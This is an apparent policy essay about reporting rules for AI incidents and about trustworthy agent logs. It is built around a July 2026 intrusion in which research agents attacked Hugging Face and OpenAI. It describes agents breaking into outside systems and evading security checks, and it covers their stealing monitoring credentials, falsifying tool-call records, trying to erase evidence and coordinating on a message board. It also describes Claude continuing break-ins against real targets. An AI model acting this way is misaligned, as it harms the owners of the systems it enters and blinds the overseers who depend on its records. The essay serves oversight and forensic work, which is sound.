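Without such powers, officials mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, quotes the letter in a list of complaints reproduced by thezvi, and says Anthropic later walked it back. Misconfiguration explains why Claude had internet access, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. A congressional committee with the transcripts could have checked the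 letter against them.

In the New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, says he believes the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but can't be sure, "because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that there was "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". That is an overstatement, because California and the European Union both had reporting laws by July 2026, though those laws require much less evidence than one might expect.

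### Reporting, preserving and inspecting

A duty to report obliges the developer to send the authority an account of the incident, and a duty to preserve forbids it from deleting the records behind that account. Only a power to inspect gives the authority evidence that the developer did not select, because it lets the authority read the records itself. That power is of little use if the developer has already deleted the transcripts.

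California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition of a reportable incident almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

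In Europe, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" serious incidents. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out how to do this. Following the code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show compliance another way. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a recorded talk, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as signatories.

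| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the report contains | What the developer must keep | Can the authority demand transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Unredacted originals of safety documents it published with redactions, for five years | The Act gives no such power |
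| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours as in California | The same four items | The same | Not under the Act as it stands, but the office may make rules that require more information after an incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model, to the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | "Relevant information" and possible corrective measures | A record of serious incidents, for no stated period | Probably, under Article 91, where the Commission needs them to assess compliance |
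| EU Code of Practice | Signatory, to the same authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | First the chain of events and a description of available material; later a root cause analysis | Documentation of all relevant information gathered, for at least five years | The code adds no power, but Article 91 still applies |

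A developer could fit the report required by California or New York on one page, with nothing attached. This was deliberate in California, where a State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's original act went a little further. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it would have let the state's attorney general read each developer's unredacted safety protocol. A protocol is a plan, not evidence about an incident, but officials could at least have read what the company had redacted from the public version. Under the final act, the new office may consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". That seems broad enough to cover transcripts, but the office would have to write the rule first.

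The EU code requires more. The final report has to include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The initial report only has to describe the material that shows the model's involvement. That is still useful, because the AI Office would then know which records exist and could ask for them.

Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the documentation that Article 55 requires, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission may fine a provider that supplies incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Commission may request access to the model and its source code, and may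 appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Such access could have answered questions that METR had to leave open because it could not run OpenAI's research model. Enforcement of these rules began only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Preservation is the weakest part of the American laws. Neither state's act requires a developer to keep transcripts, even after it has filed a report. The Commission takes the problem more seriously. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, summarises the Commission's reasoning that early signs of an incident are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time the provider notices it. The code's five-year retention period is therefore welcome, but it applies to "documentation of all relevant information gathered". A cautious company would take that to include the transcripts,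 but another might keep a summary and delete the originals.

### The rules applied to Hugging Face

OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August, so none of these rules would have produced an earlier announcement. The code would also have required updates at least every four weeks, so OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office one by 22 August, four days before it published its technical report.

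All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that never searches its transcripts may never breach them. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since the deadline can also start running when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The code comes closest to requiring developers to search for incidents, because signatories have to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. These reviews would help find incidents that outsiders have already noticed, but not break-ins that only the transcripts reveal.

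It is also doubtful whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as an incident in California. Three of the Act's four definitions require death, bodily injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported anything close to that. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, so the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't meet it directly, though it might apply to the attack OpenAI's agents also made on OpenAI.

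European law defines a serious incident differently. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and credentials might count as harm to property, and stolen personal data might involve fundamental rights, but a lawyer could argue either way. The code of practice removes most of that doubt by naming "cyberattacks" among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days. It remains uncertain whether the European rules cover the model at all.

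### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets this in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* to mean that the Act regulates only models that companies have placed on the EU market. OpenAI says the main model in the intrusion was a research prototype that it never meant to release. The Next Web therefore identifies the exclusion of such models as a gap in Article 55.

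The European Commission's *Recital 115* doesn't narrow the gap, because a recital explains a law and can't extend a duty to models that the definition excludes. It calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which could be read as covering unreleased models, since development normally comes before release. But companies also go on developing models that are already on sale, so the wording makes sense without covering abandoned prototypes.

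The code similarly applies "along the entire model lifecycle". If OpenAI had later released the prototype, the AI Office could have argued that the July tests were an early part of that lifecycle. That argument has little basis if a model is never released.

The best of the three is about internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains when a company can treat a model as internal and so outside the rules. It must meet all three conditions. The company must use the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service, the use must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk. However, the exception matters only once the developer has built the model into a system that it has put into service or made available on the market. Running a prototype through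 a hacking test is hard to describe as either. The Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions internal processes "affecting the rights of natural persons in the Union". That might cover a test whose agents used Europeans' stolen credentials, although the phrase was probably written with more ordinary uses in mind.

Article 55 probably did not require OpenAI to report what the prototype did, but the Commission may still have two ways to reach the evidence. One is through the roughly 35 of the 700 agents in the attack (about 5%) that did not run on the prototype and presumably ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI already offered that model in the EU, the rules covered its part in the attack, and nobody could explain what those agents did without reading the messages they exchanged with the others.

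Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. According to The Next Web, the agents read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If any of that infrastructure protected models on sale in Europe, the Commission would have a reason to request the transcripts under Article 91, whichever model produced them.

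The market rule could similarly split the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, making the break-ins by Opus 4.7 reportable but not the one by the internal research model. A developer that cancels a model's release after an alarming incident may also never have to report that incident. California avoids this problem because it defines a frontier model by computing power, regardless of release. Its report form also asks whether the incident involved internal use.

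### Behaviour during an evaluation

California and New York define deception in the same words. The definition covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must be evidence that the risk of a catastrophe has "materially increased".

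The exemption is sensible because developers deliberately tempt models into deception to test them. Requiring developers to report every deception in these tests would flood the authority with results and might discourage testing. The exemption applies only to the definition about deception, so a developer would still have to report a death caused by a loss of control over an agent during a test.

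The exemption probably doesn't apply in the July case. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, which ExploitGym was not testing for. OpenAI could reply that it had removed safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and that getting around controls is part of hacking. That reply is weak, because a test of hacking ability does not authorise getting around the tester's own controls.

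The facts fit the rest of the definition fairly well. According to The Next Web, METR found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. METR also found that agents had falsified some tool calls, and the secrets they read included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If OpenAI judged honestly, it probably should have reported the attack on its own systems, though it might not have had to report the one on Hugging Face.

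The public can't easily find out whether it did, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report, which will contain only anonymised and combined information.

The phrase "against the frontier developer" excludes more of the 2026 incidents than the evaluation exemption does. Claude attacked strangers' systems in Irregular's tests, but nothing published suggests that it was deceiving Anthropic, so those break-ins would fall outside the definition even if they had happened in everyday use. Legislators could fix this by adding a category for any model that enters an outsider's systems without permission, whether during a test or otherwise.

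### What officials could demand in late 2026

At the federal level, the main proposals were still bills. Subramanyam co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The New York Times article describes the two bills as bipartisan proposals for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Anthropic had shared its own draft bill with Congress, and the draft then leaked. thezvi calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

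The executive branch acted first. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its latest incidents, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected and to fix such incidents. Anthropic's incidents included 20 incomplete visa applications that its agents had submitted through a State Department web form, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying Bloomberg. The Insider describes the administration's instruction as an obligation, but mentions no deadline, penalty or duty to hand over records. The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's new AI oversight body, condemned the unauthorised use of government and other systems. It then said that the company had told it the activity was over, so the oversight body was relying on the developer's word.

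Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate without a new AI law. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, though enforcing a subpoena against an unwilling company can take a long time. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue civil investigative demands, which are formal orders for documents and testimony. Given its remit, it would ask whether a developer had misled customers about safety or security. It could well need transcripts for that, but not necessarily a full explanation of why the agents attacked.

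States have already used their ordinary powers. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later. Both steps go beyond anything in SB 53. The preservation demand matters even if the states never read the documents, because it would make routine deletion much harder for OpenAI to justify.

Officials may also hear from staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the Act, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. An engineer in such a role who thought the company had wrongly decided not to report could use that protection. SB 53 doesn't extend it to other staff, although California's general whistleblower law may cover them.

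In Australia, where an agent reportedly got into the Medicare portal, a parliamentary inquiry could ask for more than California's regulator can. Committees can normally summon witnesses and order them to produce documents, and under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 either house can fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt. An inquiry could use these powers on OpenAI's staff and records in Australia, but it would struggle to enforce an order for transcripts on servers in the United States. The fine would also be too small to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. The inquiry's practical leverage would be publicity and the government's choice of whether to keep buying OpenAI's products.

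### Objections and replies

One objection is duplication. A developer that discovered an intrusion like the one in July in 2027 could owe reports to California, New York and the EU within 15 days, besides anything general cybersecurity law requires, while its engineers were still trying to stop the agents. Common forms would help, and MLex (2025) reported that the European Commission had published a template for incidents involving systemic-risk models. California and New York will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if their regulators approve it. Repeating four basic facts to several offices takes little work, but separate demands for thousands of transcripts would be a serious burden, so one authority should probably collect the evidence and share it with the others.

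Critics also doubt that officials could understand the reports they received. California's go to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's go to a financial regulator. Even METR's specialists could not properly read all the transcripts they had at OpenAI. New York at least plans to charge large developers for its office's running costs. The EU's answer is more promising, because the Commission can appoint outside experts. METR or a similar group could then do much the same work as before, but the authority would set the terms, and the developer could not prevent the group from returning. Governments can also hire people who understand AI agents, as the UK AI Security Institute has done.

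The risk of leaks is a stronger objection. A government archive of unredacted transcripts would hold working attack methods and other organisations' credentials, which would make it an attractive target for hackers. Inspectors could avoid much of this risk by reading the records at the developer's offices, as METR did, and taking away only what they need. The laws also restrict further disclosure. Article 55 brings trade secrets under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and both states exempt incident reports from public records requests.

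That secrecy also keeps the reports from the people an agent has harmed. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's may pass them to other government bodies. Neither list includes the affected party. The Act lets members of the public file reports in California, so Hugging Face could file its own, but that would not entitle it to read OpenAI's report. Compulsory disclosure would help victims only if the authority also had to tell them what the records showed about their own systems.

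Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is disputed because Congress might leave the states with less than they have now. Supporters argue that a single national rule would end the duplication. But thezvi thinks Anthropic's draft would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin adds that some of the draft's wording appeared intended to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version. By thezvi's summary, Amodei also accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

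Congress could create a national system without cutting off the states' access to evidence. New York's act offers a model: a developer that follows an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state's must send the state a copy of each report at the same time. A broader federal law could do harm if it also overrode the states' ordinary investigative powers, because Alabama's subpoena rests on those powers and no AI-specific law in force in the United States would replace it.

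## Whether transcripts are complete, true and readable

Whether an organisation publishes transcripts, summarises them, shows them to investigators or gives them to a regulator, it assumes that they show what the agent did. METR's inquiry at OpenAI is the best test of this assumption so far, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts from one incident and could compare them with a separate record, the agents' message board. Most of the material proved reliable, but the agents had been trying to falsify their own records, and the investigators themselves could read only a small part of the transcripts.

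### Tool calls with false results

Investigators usually trust the recorded replies to tool calls more than any other part of a transcript, because ordinary software writes them, not the model. In July, agents found ways to make that software record false replies. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" had "SPOOFTEST" recorded as its reply. Later versions of the technique let an agent run one command while the transcript showed another.

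The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and hoped to stage a solution that looked honest. In the cases METR saw, when they reasoned about tampering, it was always to fool that program, never people. This is mildly reassuring about their motives, but a false record misleads a human reader just as well.

All the falsified calls METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR also looked for subtler cases, and for runs in which an agent had falsified many calls to achieve something, and found none. It can't rule them out, because good tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. It doubts that they exist because it would expect to see some cases between the crude tests and an undetectable forgery. That seems reasonable, since agents posted their techniques on the message board and copied one another's, so an advance by one agent would probably have spread. But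 METR admits that it did not search the board thoroughly for signs of such an advance.

The tampering also had limits that help investigators. An agent had to prepare for it with actions that appear in the transcript, so a reader who finds those actions knows to distrust the tool calls from that point on. Even after preparing, the agent could not receive any output that the transcript did not record.

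The count of 96 is a minimum, because the search that produced it missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR's first search for deception had found none of the falsified calls.

The agents were much less careful about their reasoning. After the "SPOOFTEST" trial, for example, the agent wrote excitedly in its reasoning that the trick had worked. METR searched for agents that had manipulated their chain of thought to fool the scoring program and found no evidence of any. So an investigator with the raw chain of thought can use it to check the tool calls, which someone with only the commands and replies can't do. METR isn't sure why the agents didn't manipulate their reasoning, and agents that expected people to read it might be less candid.

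Agents also tried to delete entries that incriminated them. The logs they could reach were local copies, and OpenAI's system recorded the real transcripts separately. METR saw no successful edit up to 13 July. But by 19 July agents had taken over more of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board in between, since they had little reason to, but it had no transcripts from those days to check.

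### Missing activity

METR tested its estimates of the missing action times by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the estimates' accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had another close by. Errors of this size would rarely matter in a dispute about which morning something happened, but the estimates are not precise enough to establish which of two agents acting seconds apart influenced the other.

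The transcripts were also missing stretches of activity because the agents' working environments sometimes reset. A reset wiped recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after they discovered the board. Its first calculation gave 7.5%, which it considers too high for reasons that OpenAI removed from the report.

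The missing 3–4% may not have been lost at random, so it may contain more than its share of what investigators most want to see. METR saw weak signs that some resets resulted from the agents' tampering experiments. Some agents also tried to cause resets to erase evidence, though METR found no sign that any succeeded. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after its agent first falsified a tool call, probably because the attempt crashed something.

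To find out how much was missing overall, METR repeated on the full set of transcripts the tracing check that had exposed the gaps in OpenAI's first selection. Of 100 random messages posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files, an AI agent traced 93 to the exact tool call that wrote them. For six more it found the agent that wrote the message, or whose script sent it, but not the action. It could not trace the last one. (The rows of the table in METR's appendix add up to 101, so METR probably counted one message twice.)

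A sample of 100 messages can look better than the whole set by luck, and a confidence bound allows for this. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the true share of traceable messages at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur only 5% of the time. If the true share is *p*, the chance of tracing all 100 messages is *p*¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 97.0%. If 99 are traced, the bound is the *p* at which the chance of tracing 99 or more is 5%. Solving *p*¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*⁹⁹(1 − *p*) = 0.05 gives 95.3%.

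| Standard of success | Messages traced | 95% lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect result, for comparison | 100 of 100 | 97.0% |
| The search found the agent | 99 of 100 | 95.3% |
| The search found the exact action | 93 of 100 | 87.3% |

METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The sample only just supports "over 95%". METR also believes it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The 93 exact matches fit that estimate, but would also fit a true share of 88%. METR's separate estimate of the losses from resets makes the higher figure more believable. If the error in the table means there were 92 exact matches, the bound falls by about a percentage point.

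The bound accounts only for sampling error. The tracing agent had instructions to try creative methods if its first search failed, which may have led it to find false matches. The check also started from messages, so it could not reveal a missing agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting. The board held more than 60,000 messages besides the files, so if METR's sample was typical, one in a hundred, or over 600, came from agents that METR could not identify.

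Even so, this is a much better result than METR got from the transcripts OpenAI had first selected. Few incidents are likely to allow such a check, which was possible only because the agents had left a second record in a different place. If an agent worked alone and posted nothing, an investigator would need network or server logs for the same check.

### Why AI agents did the reading

METR had three investigators and six days to review 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens each. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, or about 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

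The transcripts were hard to read as well as long. Losey reports a complaint by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, that some advanced systems have begun to communicate in a compressed English shorthand that people struggle to follow in real time. The agents' messages in July were strings of capitals, task numbers and invented names, and METR found them hard to interpret without knowing what the agent that wrote them had been doing. The agents had also cut files into pieces before posting them. METR identified 5,855 files on the board and could fully decode 4,489. The other 1,366 were incomplete, corrupted or otherwise impossible to rebuild.

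METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or warning a human. For every section of every transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators checked what they could, but the reports alone came to well over a thousand pages, and METR did not have time to make much use of several of them.

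METR caught some of the resulting errors and may have missed similar ones. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, and METR judges that three to six of them were genuine.

The credulity that METR's Hjalmar Wijk complained of is more worrying than scattered mistakes, because checking a few examples may not reveal it. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message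 board had approved the change.

METR's findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust depending on how it reached them. A simple text search picked out nearly all the transcripts in the final set, and anyone with the data could repeat it and get the same result. The finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people is less certain, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counts as deception, and a model that reads transcripts too charitably would get that judgement wrong. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which is some support, but they also used automated systems to look for severe deception.

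Because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, METR worried that reading about agents colluding might make the model more inclined to collude with them. METR didn't notice any lies in the analysis, but it isn't confident that it would have caught them. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no team of people could have done the work in the time available.

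Investigators could estimate how many falsifications an AI reader misses by planting a few dozen transcripts with known falsifications among the real ones and counting how many it finds. They could also have a second, unrelated model repeat the most important searches, and a person could then read the passages on which the two models disagreed. Sending the transcripts to a rival developer's model would give OpenAI's data to a competitor, but investigators could avoid this by running a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's own machines.

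### Safety filters that block the analysis

The filters that stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models on its logs in July can obstruct anyone investigating an attack, because the records are full of attack commands and stolen credentials. Losey reports Wolf as saying that one model replied that it was not allowed to touch cybersecurity and offered a way to apply for an approved corporate programme, which does little to help a company during an intrusion.

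Hugging Face solved this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, which also kept the intruder's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The company advises other organisations to choose and vet such a model before they need one. It says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and Wolf told an interviewer that whether a model is open or closed has little to do with how safe it is.

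METR had the same trouble inside OpenAI, where the filters interfered with its analysis until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. METR calls this access crucial to its work. It therefore depended on the company it was investigating for both the evidence and the tool to analyse it, and OpenAI could have severely hindered the inquiry just by leaving the standard filters on. Outsiders using a commercial model to study published transcripts could expect similar refusals. Developers could prevent many of these problems by approving incident responders and investigators in advance, so that nobody has to apply for access during an attack.

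### Logs that the agent cannot write

The most direct remedy for a false or incomplete transcript is another record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example. A firm's agent keeps a validly signed log that lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log doesn't show which of these happened, but without it nobody would know about the fourth email.

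Zhao proves more generally that, in a simplified model where the agent's side can leave events out of its log but never invents any, the log alone can never establish that the agent followed a rule every time. An agent that broke the rule and left that out could produce the same log as one that didn't break it, and no method of reading the log alone can tell the two cases apart. The log can still help to prove a violation. For example, a log entry for a sent email is enough if a complete, independent record of approvals shows that nobody approved it.

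Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's scaffold kept about itself. The protections built into that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28. With a sample this small, the outside log's result is also consistent with a true detection rate of about 90%, by the same calculation as for METR's messages. The difference between the two logs is still hard to explain by chance.

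For an AI agent, the outside record could come from a sensor on the host machine that logs which programs ran, and from a network log of where the traffic went. An investigator would match each tool call in the transcript to the same event in those logs. A command that appears only in the transcript, or only in the sensor's log, needs an explanation. In July, OpenAI discovered the intrusion after this sort of monitoring raised an alert about unusual requests to its identity systems. OpenAI now plans more sensors on host machines and a common standard of monitoring across its research systems. The sensors should send their records to another machine immediately, because on 19 July agents gained full control of a machine underneath their environment and could have switched off any sensor there or edited any records stored on it.

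Independent logs can also fail without anyone tampering with them. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on its status page that it had lost some audit logs for its developer platform after engineers moved part of the service and left out one setting. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of log entries. It learned of the loss from a customer. Such an alarm takes little effort to set up, and so does a regular test entry whose absence someone would notice.

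### Write-once storage and chain of custody

A true record can still change after it is stored. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking changes and deletions until a set date, even by administrators. That protection matters with AI agents, which repeatedly obtained administrator rights in July. However, it may also prevent the company from erasing personal data when the law requires it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling and logging what agents may do, deals with that conflict by separating the contents of an entry from the evidence that the entry existed. When the retention period ends, the system erases the contents, logs the erasure, and keeps a fingerprint of the contents and the decision it made. An investigator can then prove that an agent's request went through on a certain day, even though nobody can still read it.

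Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. For a copy of an agents' message board, it might go as follows:

1. The person who makes the copy writes down the time, the source and the software, then computes a fingerprint, which is a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes.
2. They lock the first copy in write-once storage, and everyone works from duplicates.
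3. At each handover, the giver and the receiver both recompute the fingerprint and sign for it.
4. Anyone who filters, decodes or adds to the data saves the program they used and notes what it left out.
5. Anyone who analyses the data with AI saves the model's version, its instructions and its output.

The last two steps would take the most work in a case like July's. METR's 70,000 messages and files came from a copy with about 20 million entries, which AI-written programs had filtered, sorted and partly decoded. Another team would need those programs to reproduce the count. Losey makes the same argument about defenders, saying that if Hugging Face's own AI analysis later becomes evidence, the model's configuration and the data it reviewed may matter as much as the attack logs.

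OpenAI assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. If OpenAI had given an outsider a fingerprint of the full set on 20 July, anyone who received the set later could have confirmed that nobody had changed it since that date. The fingerprint would not have helped detect anything that happened to the records earlier.

The usual references on handling digital evidence are Special Publication 800-86 (2006) from NIST, the American standards institute, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012). Both long predate AI agents, but their basic advice about copying and documenting evidence still applies. Standards for AI logs were still unfinished in September 2026. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, had reached its final draft and that a European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A separate draft from the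 IETF, which sets internet standards, requires records that reveal tampering, but Zhao points out that the draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested and not the details, such as who would receive an email.

### A three-record hash chain

A hash chain links the entries of a log using a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short fingerprint. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

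In a toy version that is easy to work by hand, each record has a number and the chain starts from a fingerprint of 1. Each record's fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the record's number and dividing by 97.

| Record | Its number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened file 12 | 12 | 10 × 1 + 12 = 22 | 22 |
| The agent sent 40 customer rows to an outside address | 40 | 10 × 22 + 40 = 260 | 66 |
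| The agent deleted 5 temporary files | 5 | 10 × 66 + 5 = 665 | 83 |

Suppose someone later changes 40 rows to 4. Anyone who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 30, but the log has 66. If the editor replaces the 66 with 30, the third fingerprint should be 14, but the log still has 83. The editor can replace that too, which makes the whole chain consistent. The forgery can then be detected only if someone recorded the 83 when the log was new and kept it where the editor couldn't change it.

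Now suppose the agent falsified the record from the start, logging 4 rows when 40 left. The fingerprints are 22, 30 and 14, and the outsider writes down 14. Every later check will succeed, although the record is false. The agent could also leave out the second record. The chain would then run 22, 31, and nothing would look wrong.

Real systems use much stronger functions. The toy function has only 97 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another record with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. It also numbers its entries, and its checking tool reports whether the first break is a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry. Checkers can use the numbers to detect an entry that someone removed later, but not one that the system never wrote.

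Methods for making tampering with records detectable are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for preserving agent runs, traces them to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping. Schneier and Kelsey later designed logs in which an intruder who takes over a machine cannot secretly alter entries made before the break-in. *NovaFabric* applies these methods to a complete agent session, which it seals with a signature and a time stamp from a trusted service.

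The newer designs differ mostly in who keeps the outside copy of the latest fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* suggests locked storage or a public log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain, a ledger shared by many parties. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the append-only log itself, people still have to trust the operator. After an incident, then, a developer's hash chain is persuasive only if an evaluator, a regulator or someone else outside the company already holds a fingerprint from before the dispute.

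In July, a hash chain would have verified all 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls as unaltered, because they were already false when the system wrote them. It would have been more useful for addressing METR's doubts about the days before OpenAI copied the message board. If someone outside OpenAI had held hourly fingerprints from 8 July, METR could have checked whether agents had changed any earlier entries after gaining administrator rights.

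A developer may not want a stream of fingerprints to reveal how many agents it runs and when. It can avoid this by sending one fingerprint for the whole log at fixed intervals, such as every hour, whether or not anything has happened. The outsider then learns nothing about the runs until the developer has to produce the log.

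## What a shared transcript gives away

Unlike a fingerprint of a log, a shared transcript reveals its contents, and most of the potential harm falls on people and organisations other than the developer. The developer may lose trade secrets, but the passwords in a transcript often belong to the organisation that the agent broke into, and the personal data may belong to people who have never heard of the incident. A developer that decides alone what to remove therefore has a stronger reason to protect its own secrets than to protect anyone else's.

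### Trade secrets

A rival who reads a model's raw chain of thought can learn something about how the developer trained it. For example, the agents in July showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and METR suggests that this may come from their training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. With thousands of pages of reasoning, an outsider could make many such guesses, including about what the training rewarded.

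Agents also mention facts that their developer would like to keep private. In July they often told one another how much of their budget remained, which would show a competitor how much work OpenAI lets an agent do on one task. METR's report replaces these figures with bracketed words such as "large" or "small". This hides little that readers need to understand the agents' behaviour. They can still learn, for example, that one agent gave up a very large remaining budget to run an experiment for the others.

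Distillation is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copier collects problems with the stronger model's reasoning and answers, then trains its own model to predict that text piece by piece. The reasoning is valuable because it contains the intermediate steps, so the copy can learn how to work through a problem as well as what the answer is. This is probably one reason providers return only summaries of the reasoning.

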